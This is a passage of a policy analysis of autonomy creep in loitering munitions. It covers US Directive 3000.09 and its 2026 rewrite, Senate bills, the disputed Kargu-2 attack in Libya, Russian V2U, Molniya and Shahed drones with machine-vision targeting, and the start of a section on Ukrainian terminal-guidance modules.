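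The last update addresses a common problem in which the tracker loses the truck behind some trees and the munition flies on with nothing to attack. The new software searches the picture for the closest match and follows that. If the match is the same truck, the operator's choice still stands, but if it is a similar truck, the software has selected a target that no person chose. The operator picked one truck, and the directive doesn't accept a class such as "trucks of this type" as a specific target group. If the designers intend the munition to attack a similar truck, it is an autonomous weapon, and it needs both senior reviews because it is a modification of a non-autonomous weapon.

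The word "intend" makes this boundary hard to enforce. If the designers meant the software to find the original truck again and it picks the wrong one, the munition is still semi-autonomous, and the result is an "unintended engagement" under the directive. The code and the damage could be the same if the designers had intended the software to choose a different truck.

The rule is also hard to apply to target groups. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A commander selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. On a strict reading they should not, because software would have to decide which tanks those were.

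The operator may be unable to notice when the munition switches trucks, because the link may already be down. The manufacturer's engineers would know that the software can do this, but they might honestly describe the update as better tracking behind obstacles. Army testers could discover it by putting two similar trucks in the same test. The directive calls for more testing when software changes after the initial operational tests, and the testers are supposed to identify any new way of operating. The three senior officials would learn of it only after someone in the Army recognised the result as target selection and sent the munition up for review.

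The Pentagon's operational testing office, which directs much of this later testing, may also have fewer staff. The 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Oversight or permission?

The directive may have been written without gradual change in mind. Its review process is designed for a project that starts on a known date and ends with a finished weapon, but a munition can gain functions through updates long after soldiers have started using it. Nobody is responsible for assessing the small changes together, so the link-loss function and the recognition software both pass without senior review.

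But the text better supports the view that the drafters deliberately permitted most of this. They listed terminal guidance and the identification of potential targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. They also wrote a rule for modifications that turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and made commanders responsible for preventing anyone from modifying or using a weapon in this way without approval. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The drafters are unlikely to have written these provisions without considering gradual change.

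Officials have been fairly open about what the directive allows. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy when the revision came out in January 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He attributed the timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense also quoted him as saying the revision left the approval requirements unchanged. Another official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme.

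Critics and supporters of the revision agreed that it would probably make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained to Breaking Defense that the directive helps the United States develop them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it would encourage project managers to proceed, because they now knew what they had to do. Scharre pointed out that the 2012 version had required a review without explaining how to get one. The revision added a flowchart and the advisory working group.

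The Pentagon did make a general decision about human control. Software may track and propose targets, and with senior approval it may select them. This is evidence against describing US policy as a whole as autonomy creep. The policy's weakness is that it relies on the people who make a seemingly small change to recognise when it is a large one. We also learn little about the Switchblade from the general decision, because its category exempted it from the one process in which senior officials would have had to consider how much of an attack software should carry out.

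### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's name for the defence secretary, 90 days to update it and required a review every year. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change. Annual reviews could reveal a gradual shift much sooner than reviews every ten years, but they would also give officials a chance to loosen the rule a little every year.

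The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 text remained the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a version without publishing it, but it would still have to notify the defence committees.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. He also warned that adversaries might trigger accidents involving hastily fielded weapons to get allies to withdraw access to their bases.

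In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". This doesn't match the directive's text, which defines weapons that select targets without further human input and provides a way to approve them. Horowitz, now out of government, was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the human decision to use force into law.

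The Pentagon has also changed its targeting doctrine, which guides how staff choose and approve targets. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new version in April that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint targeting publication has changed, and mentions 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm. Its summary of the targeting changes doesn't mention AI, so the claim about AI rests on Bloomberg's documents. If that claim is right, the doctrine could affect the operator who confirms boxes on a screen more than a new directive would, because the existing directive already allows software to propose targets.

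The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is about whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government. In January 2026 the department adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms against using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according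 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. NSPM-11 takes a similar position to the Pentagon's, directing agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend.

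### Congress and the new drone command

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. Changing the rules would then take an act of Congress, whereas a president can have a directive rewritten with a memorandum. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the bill on 10 June 2026, taking most of the language on autonomous weapons from a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier.

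The committee's draft is much more specific than the directive about what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could show that a munition had switched trucks, if the data survived the explosion or reached the operator before it. The draft also tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its sponsors don't want to stop these weapons.

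The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as Coons and Reed introduced it, would also change who conducts reviews and what needs review. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify a weapon before development, and again before fielding after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The bill requires fewer senior approvals than the directive, but it covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. Recognition software that proposes targets would probably need verification under the bill, even though the directive doesn't require senior approval for it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

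Verification would expire after three years, and weapons that were exempt under the directive could also have to go through the new process. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a check on gradual growth in autonomy. Its weakness is that a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. The bill appears to compare each variant with a version that officials reviewed, which should stop a long series of small changes from passing unexamined. But it doesn't define "substantially similar", so the manufacturer of the truck-switching munition could argue that only the tracker had improved.

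A further clause would let the secretary exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. This would give elected politicians a chance to refuse a particular weapon because it had too little human supervision, a chance the directive has never given them. As of NOTUS's report in June, the Senate's defence bill had not yet reached the floor.

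The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who would buy and use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a planning memo of 30 November and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that it sets 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

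They describe the mission as integrating industry and the armed forces, building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". A single headquarters that can see every drone programme might notice more easily than several separate offices when a tracker starts choosing targets. But its commander will have a deadline and a mission to build quickly and cheaply, and under the current directive a munition that stays semi-autonomous is quicker to field.

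## Kargu-2 in Libya: an advertised capability and an unverified attack

In May 2021, news outlets reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, might have carried out the first attack by an autonomous weapon a year earlier, during Libya's civil war. They relied on two sentences in a UN report, which do not establish that the drone chose its own target or killed anyone. No later public finding seems to have settled either point.

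### How STM advertised the drone

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry and launch. It weighs about 7 kg and can fly for half an hour and carry a warhead of about 1.3 kg up to 10 km. Its maker, STM, is mostly owned by Turkey's defence procurement agency. Turkey's armed forces received the drone in 2018 and had ordered at least 500 by June 2020, according to Watts and Bode.

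STM first showed the Kargu-2 at an arms fair. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) attributed the drone's autonomy to computer vision and deep learning, which detected, classified and tracked targets such as vehicles and people. The sales text, copied in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), advertises "both autonomous and manual modes" and an "autonomous and precise hit". Bode and Watts describe a promotional video from April 2018 in which the drone appears to identify a parked pick-up truck and then strikes it. Murat Ikinci, then STM's director, said the drones also had facial recognition (Daily Sabah, 2019).

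It is hard to tell from this what the autonomous mode did. The video also advertised "fire-and-forget" attacks on coordinates that the operator enters, which need no recognition software because a person has already chosen the place. Software that recognises a truck might start an attack or only draw a box around it for the operator to confirm. Watts and Bode found no published specification of the recognition system.

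### Two sentences in a UN report

United Nations (2021) is a 548-page report by a panel of experts on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya, where Turkey was arming the Government of National Accord in Tripoli against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Tripoli government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, later "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

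The panel gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack. The offensive began in March 2020, and most later accounts, including Bode and Watts's, date the attack to that month. According to its list of embargo violations, the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May, but the drone may have arrived earlier. Because the panel wrote "or", it is also unclear whether any particular convoy was attacked by a Kargu-2 or by a remotely piloted aircraft such as the much larger Bayraktar TB2.

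The panel also did not report any deaths from the Kargu-2. The phrase "significant casualties" appears in the next paragraph of its report, in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though Bode and Watts take it to mean losses in the battle. The panel's two sentences about autonomous weapons have no footnote. An earlier footnote on the fighting lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, research papers and social media, so readers can't tell which of these the panel relied on for the Kargu-2.

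The panel didn't say which mode the drone was in, either. A munition can attack without a data link in at least three ways:

| How the munition attacks | What a person chose | Can it hit a moving convoy? | Does software select the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to stored coordinates and explodes | A place | Only by luck | No |
| Follows an object that the operator marked before the link ended | One object | Yes | No |
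| Searches an area for objects of a stored class | A class and an area | Yes | Yes |

The word "find" suggests the last of these, which would make the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon under the US definition. But "capability" suggests that the panel may have been describing what the drone could do, perhaps based on STM's advertising. The Turkish-backed side was jamming Haftar's drones at the time, and jamming can also disrupt friendly radio links. That gave the Turkish-backed side a reason to want munitions that needed no link, but it is not evidence that it used them that way.

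The panel's account is vague partly because its task did not require it to find out which mode the Kargu-2's operators used. Supplying the weapon broke the embargo either way. The panel's list also includes a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, with no supplier named. The Harpy is designed to choose its own radar targets, so a Harpy strike in Libya would have been easier to class as autonomous than anything the panel reported about the Kargu-2.

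### How the press made it a first

New Scientist brought the passage to public attention, according to *Deadly Drones Act Alone*. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by saying that a drone that could select and engage targets on its own had attacked soldiers. It later added the qualifier "if confirmed" and said it was unclear whether anyone had died. WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), a National Public Radio story, also noted that the UN had not explicitly reported a death. Both drew on Zachary Kallenborn, who had written that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be a historic first.

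Some other accounts leave out the doubts. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* says that, according to the UN report, the drones were programmed in "autonomous mode", a phrase that does not appear in the UN paragraph. Airforce Technology, a trade reference site, attributes to the UN the claim that a Kargu-2 attacked in "a fully autonomous mode". The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the UN paragraphs in its collection of legal cases as *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, beside an article from The Verge that leaves open whether autonomous robots have started killing in war.

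Kallenborn was more careful, saying in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". Even that last claim is less certain than it sounds, because much of the public evidence of the Kargu-2's capabilities came from the company selling it.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that the drones could probably tell people from cars and buildings but could not prioritise objectives or apply the law of war. It concludes that they were probably "not quite killer robots", and counts programming the mission as a form of human control. The US definition is much broader because it doesn't require the software to make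 any legal judgement.

### STM's new wording

In June 2021 STM's head, Güleryüz, said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Bode and Watts record that a company spokesperson later called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified". Güleryüz did acknowledge that the software helped with navigation and with telling humans, animals and vehicles apart.

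A month later, STM (2021) omitted even that acknowledgement from a press release announcing the Kargu's first export. The company said that operators had complete control of each mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". But in the preceding paragraph, it attributed the drone's effectiveness partly to its "target recognition system". STM's brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, from about the same time, no longer calls the Kargu an autonomous attack drone and says that the operator "fully" performs the strike. But it also lists automatic target recognition among the drone's features.

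Bode and Watts infer that STM probably changed its language rather than the technology. The timing supports this inference, as does the fact that the recognition system stayed on the feature list. STM's descriptions of another drone, the small fixed-wing Alpagu, also show how loosely it uses the word "autonomous". The 2021 brochure describes the Alpagu's strikes as "man-in-the-loop", with autonomy only in navigation. A brochure from about 2024 calls it an "autonomous tactical attack UAV" that can operate "autonomously or with remote control".

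The inference is fairly strong, since there is no sign that STM removed a function in the spring of 2021, but it is much weaker as evidence that the Kargu-2 could attack alone. The drone may have had that ability all along, in which case the newer descriptions understate it. Or it may always have needed an operator's approval, and the early advertisements exaggerated. Bode and Watts say that STM's denials explicitly contradict its earlier marketing, but an attack on coordinates that an operator has entered is compatible with a human choosing the target. The offer of an "autonomous and precise hit" on a vehicle or person is harder to reconcile with a drone that only navigates autonomously.

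STM says it has upgraded the Kargu since 2018 in response to user feedback. The software in a drone that reached Libya in 2020 may therefore differ from both what the 2018 video showed and what Güleryüz described in 2021.

### More buyers and a radio seeker

The controversy doesn't appear to have stopped sales. STM did not name its first foreign customer, but it was reportedly Azerbaijan. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reproduces a still from an Azerbaijani defence ministry video, which shows a soldier operating a Kargu in June 2024. STM had exported the drone to more than ten countries by September 2023, according to Daily Sabah (2023). The company later announced the drone's first export with an armour-piercing warhead in *KARGU UAV with Armor-Piercing Warhead Secures First Export Deal* (2025).

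In January 2026 STM announced a sale of the Kargu and Alpagu to an unnamed country in both NATO and the European Union. *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) calls the deal an "autonomous systems project", but also says that operators entirely control both drones in "target detection and engagement". STM is again using autonomy as a selling point, but it now also promises human control.

Other STM material describes a larger role for software in detection. STM's *KARGU* web page advertises swarm software that recognises and classifies objects and tracks target priorities across several drones. The company has also developed a radio seeker, which finds transmitters much as the Harpy's receiver does. The 2021 brochure lists both "automatic target selection" and user-assisted selection among the seeker's functions. STM (2025) reported successful field tests against FPV drone threats. According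 to STM's 2026 *KARGU* brochure, the seeker can "autonomously detect" air defences, jammers and the controllers of FPV drones, while a person remains in the loop for the attack.

The Harpy targets air-defence radars, which are military by nature, but this seeker targets FPV controllers, which are usually in somebody's hands, and civilians fly drones with similar equipment. If software were allowed to attack such a signal without approval, it would in effect be selecting a person. STM says an operator decides whether to attack.

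### What an outside investigator could check

Suppose an army promises that an operator approves every Kargu-2 strike, and an investigator later finds a burnt-out truck. Fragments may identify the munition. A surviving processor may show that the munition could run recognition software, which is the kind of evidence Russian wreckage in Ukraine has provided. But the processor probably won't show whether the software chose this truck. Proof that the radio link was down wouldn't show that either, because the operator could have marked the truck before losing the link.

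Better evidence would come from the mission settings, the ground station's records and the operator's account, but the army under investigation controls all three. In Libya, the panel was also accusing Turkey of breaking the embargo, so Turkey had little reason to volunteer such evidence. UNIDIR thinks more information might not have made the story much clearer, partly because people disagree about how much human involvement counts as control.

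A rule that an operator must approve each strike therefore depends heavily on an army's willingness to enforce it on itself. An opponent, or a legislature in a country that supplies the weapon, can't confirm compliance from the wreckage and the manufacturer's brochure. Such a rule can still be useful. Much of the law of war depends on what a commander knew or intended, which outsiders seldom see, yet armies train soldiers to follow it and sometimes punish violations.

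A weapon's capabilities are easier to check before anyone uses it. Instead of relying on STM's description, the European buyer could put several vehicles in front of a Kargu, cut the radio link before the operator marks one, and see whether the drone attacks. The result would hold only for the software version and settings tested, so the buyer would have to repeat the test after updates. The buyer would also need access to any disabled modes, because a drone that doesn't attack in the test might do so after someone changes a setting.

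There is little public evidence that anyone with authority decided how much the Kargu-2 should do on its own. STM added the recognition functions and advertised them for counter-terrorism and asymmetric warfare. The procurement agency that owns most of STM was well placed to set a limit. But when its president, İsmail Demir, welcomed the first export in 2021, he spoke of the drone's effectiveness and of serving friendly nations. Turkey may have imposed limits privately, but the clearest public commitment is STM's "man-in-the-loop" principle. That principle became prominent only after the reports about Libya, and it does not by itself bind the armies that buy the drone.

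## Russia's Lancet, V2U and Shahed drones

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with loitering munitions that relied on people to choose their targets. By 2026 it was also launching drones with no radio link, some of which appear to choose their own targets. The evidence comes from manufacturers' statements, video of strikes, and parts that Ukrainian investigators recovered from wreckage. As with the Harop and the Kargu-2, manufacturers' claims and strike video rarely reveal who or what chose the target. Wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could do, but it seldom shows what happened on a particular flight.

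### The KUB and the Lancet

ZALA Aero, a drone maker linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, developed the KUB and the Lancet, which Russia first showed in 2019. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the weapons in their catalogue, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, and none for the KUB. ZALA mentions better target recognition and resistance to jamming in general terms, but it doesn't name its military software or say how autonomous that software is, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026).

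Russian forces began using machine vision on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The target lock was unreliable at first. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Other videos showed hits on artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed a Lancet pursuing a camouflaged target. The debris video is good evidence of a tracking failure because it shows both the lock and the miss, but it doesn't show that software chose the vehicle.

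Successful strikes are harder to interpret. ZALA says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which could suggest automatic terminal guidance. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the manoeuvres in the available video looked more like a person steering. However, a Lancet operator said in an interview that during the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which then "takes over and does the job".

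CSIS traced this name to IRRA, software that ZALA supplies with civilian drones for spotting fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure. The link is plausible but not established, because it rests largely on the similar names. Either way, a reconnaissance drone finds the target, then the human crew at a ground station selects it and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet.

### Homing on cheap drones

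The Tyuvik is a light attack drone. Its developers first presented it in June 2024 and announced in May 2025 that mass production was starting. They say an operator picks the target and the drone then completes the attack by itself, even under jamming. Russian drone experts add that its autopilot uses stored maps and image recognition. The Institute for the Study of War cites no strike video or wreckage for these claims, so it is uncertain how well the Tyuvik works.

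Much more is known about the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first ones in garage workshops, and the drone appeared at the front in May 2024. The government then paid for mass production. Once the operator has marked a target, the Molniya's software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, and it continues the attack if the link to the operator fails. Like other simple trackers, the software doesn't classify the target.

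According to CSIS, every mass-produced version now has this function. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Russia had introduced the function on an expensive weapon in 2023, and two years later it was standard on a very cheap one.

The Molniya fits autonomy creep better than any of the earlier weapons do. Volunteers working with frontline soldiers developed the drone, jamming gave them a practical reason to add homing, and the state paid to produce more of what worked. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said he was fully satisfied with this decentralised, garage-level production. His approval concerned how the drones were made, and there is no public sign that anyone asked him how much of an attack their software should carry out.

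### What investigators found in the V2U

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia was using on the Sumy front. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's computer contains a Jetson Orin, a module that the US company Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision.

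A powerful chip gives a drone computing capacity but doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because the same module could compare the ground with stored photographs to navigate, or track an object that an operator had marked. An operator could also manually fly the V2U that Ukraine examined that June, using a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

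Later wreckage provided much stronger evidence. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other outside link. Nobody could have chosen or changed the target of these later drones after launch. That still leaves several possibilities, as a comparison of the usual finds shows:

| What investigators find | What it shows | What it leaves open |
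|---|---|---|
| A camera and a powerful computer | The drone could run recognition software | Whether it did, and for what purpose |
| A modem or radio | An operator could have taken control | Whether anyone did |
| No link of any kind | Nobody could choose a target or abort after launch | Whether the drone flew to stored coordinates, looked for one chosen object, or searched for a class of objects |
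| Readable code with a list of target classes | What the software was built to look for | Whether it found such an object on this flight |

CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available image-recognition program. A drone that only flew to stored coordinates would have little use for it. The program and the missing modem make it likely that the later V2Us can select targets, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. But most of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine. TechRadar's July 2026 article *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that other sources had still not independently confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U.

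The best-known V2U incident is weaker evidence of autonomy than the recovered wreckage. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the drones. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an incident entry based on Ukrainian press reports, describes injuries from V2U attacks on a market, possibly in the same incident. If software did choose the target, it is unclear whether it mistook civilians for soldiers or attacked the kind of object it was built to find.

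### Shahed-type drones gained operators

The Shahed is a long-range attack drone that Russia first bought from Iran in 2022 and now builds as the Geran. Early versions flew to stored coordinates, and operators could not contact them after launch. According to Bondar's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*, Ukrainian military sources said in December 2024 that Russia had begun equipping Shaheds with AI.

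Wreckage from June 2025 seemed to support this. A drone marked MS001 had a thermal camera and a Jetson computer. Ukrainska Pravda's *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* (2025) reported that these enabled it to identify targets by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quoted Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov, who called the MS001 a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands".

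Klochkov describes much more than the parts can prove. Another report on Shahed wreckage from that month, UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*, describes a camera and a vision module, but also a radio modem that let operators steer from up to 150 km away. An operator could have used the camera to choose the target while the computer helped with navigation or tracking.

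The most widespread change to the Geran gave people more control over it. In November 2023 one flew with a mobile modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. By June 2025 almost all carried a standard module for sending data back. That summer Russia began adding radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, and by early 2026 every series had them. Operators can now watch live video from a Geran and redirect the drone to a different target. The Harop's camera and data link had a similar effect.

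Russian drones have therefore not all become more autonomous. Engineers gave the Geran a link that was hard to jam, but removed the V2U's link and relied on its computer instead.

### Had the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that talk of an immediate revolution in AI drones was premature. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had used such drones at scale. Most drones with machine vision still needed a person to identify the target, and a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw". FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away, and the software had trouble following moving ones. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones, which send their signals through a cable and so can't be jammed.

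The Institute also expected slow progress in training better software. Russia had no equivalent of Delta, the Ukrainian system that gathers battlefield data in one place, while Ukraine was short of money, computing power and AI specialists.

Yet the same assessment mentions a Russian drone, evidently the V2U, that selected targets and reportedly needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 of them a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month, more than twice the number of Lancets it reportedly launched in September 2025. The Institute treated these flights, made in groups of two to six, as tests, but if these figures are right, the testing was already on a large scale.

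Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether Russian drones can choose their own targets. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute, told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing". A Ukrainian officer said that recognition software trained on footage of Russian tanks still missed many that pilots could see. CSIS's April study contradicted Stepanenko about the V2U. In August, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, described machine vision as widespread only for attacks on targets that an operator had already chosen. The Institute was therefore right about scale for at least another year, but by then there was much better evidence that some Russian drones could choose targets themselves.

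### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest case is an attack on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators had sent a Molniya drone to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian investigators said its software was supposed to pick the exact target there, and that engineers had trained it to recognise objects such as propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

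The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Jetson modules but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The software was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of objects to attack, which is far better evidence of autonomy than a chip alone. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's April study, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

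Some of the account still depends on Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters two other drones from the attack, but the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its module, but that doesn't establish what software was on it.

Several headlines called the drone "fully autonomous", which also obscures the human part of the decision. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and they are responsible for that choice whatever the software did afterwards. Under the US definitions, the drone might count as semi-autonomous if it could attack only the tanks at that station, because its operators had arguably selected a specific target group. If it could attack any propane tank it detected on the way, it would be autonomous. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the code set such a limit.

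The three people died because the drone couldn't fly around a building, not because the software mistook them for a target. Even perfect target recognition wouldn't have prevented the crash, but an operator with a working video link might have steered the drone clear.

### Russian policy on human control

Russia does not seem to have publicly decided to allow strikes without human approval before these features appeared. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin called military AI a priority, and in June he ordered that the next State Armament Programme, a ten-year plan for new weapons, focus on AI and other advanced technology. By then, the Lancet's target lock was well over a year old and the V2U was already in combat. The programme is classified, so it could contain undisclosed limits on autonomy.

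A draft AI law that the Russian government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, but no Article 36 review of the V2U or the self-targeting Molniya appears to be public. At the United Nations, Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

The removal of the V2U's modem seems to have been a deliberate decision. The military reason is obvious, since a drone without a link gives jammers nothing to cut. Whoever approved the change must have known that nobody would be able to call off an attack. It isn't known whether that person was an engineer, an officer or a minister, or whether they saw the change as a question of human control.

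### How each side gave the other a reason to follow

Ukraine typically invents new drone technology, and Russia then copies it and produces it at scale, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026). But Russia was ahead with target lock, which it was using on the Lancet-3 by late 2023. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision the next month. Russia was also ahead with fibre-optic drones in 2024, and Ukraine raced to catch up.

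Not all of this was imitation, since both armies were losing drones to jamming and their engineers had reason to look for similar solutions independently. Ukraine had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023, partly in response to Russian jamming. Fedorov's promise is direct evidence that the Lancet influenced Ukrainian plans, but the Lancet probably sped up existing work more than it started anything new.

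Defences against recognition software also encourage further changes to it. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Stepanenko said, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so that the software wouldn't match them to stored images. To recognise disguised aircraft, software has to accept a wider range of appearances, which may increase the risk of false matches.

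Ukraine is now testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, according to Fedorov, who has since served as defence minister and left the post. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has said that Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons no later than 2027. Such a close deadline gives Ukrainian commanders a reason to develop these drones even if they aren't sure how much the V2U does by itself. Russian commanders who hear about the tests in Crimea have much the same reason to continue developing theirs.

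## Ukraine's terminal-guidance modules

Most attacks by small FPV drones in Ukraine fail. Frontline operators told CSIS in 2024 that cheap FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. A major cause is Russian jamming, which often cuts the video link just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian companies responded with a module, usually a small camera and computer, that steers the drone through the last few hundred metres once the pilot has marked a target. The module is cheap enough that the drones it saves can justify its price.

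### How jamming breaks an attack

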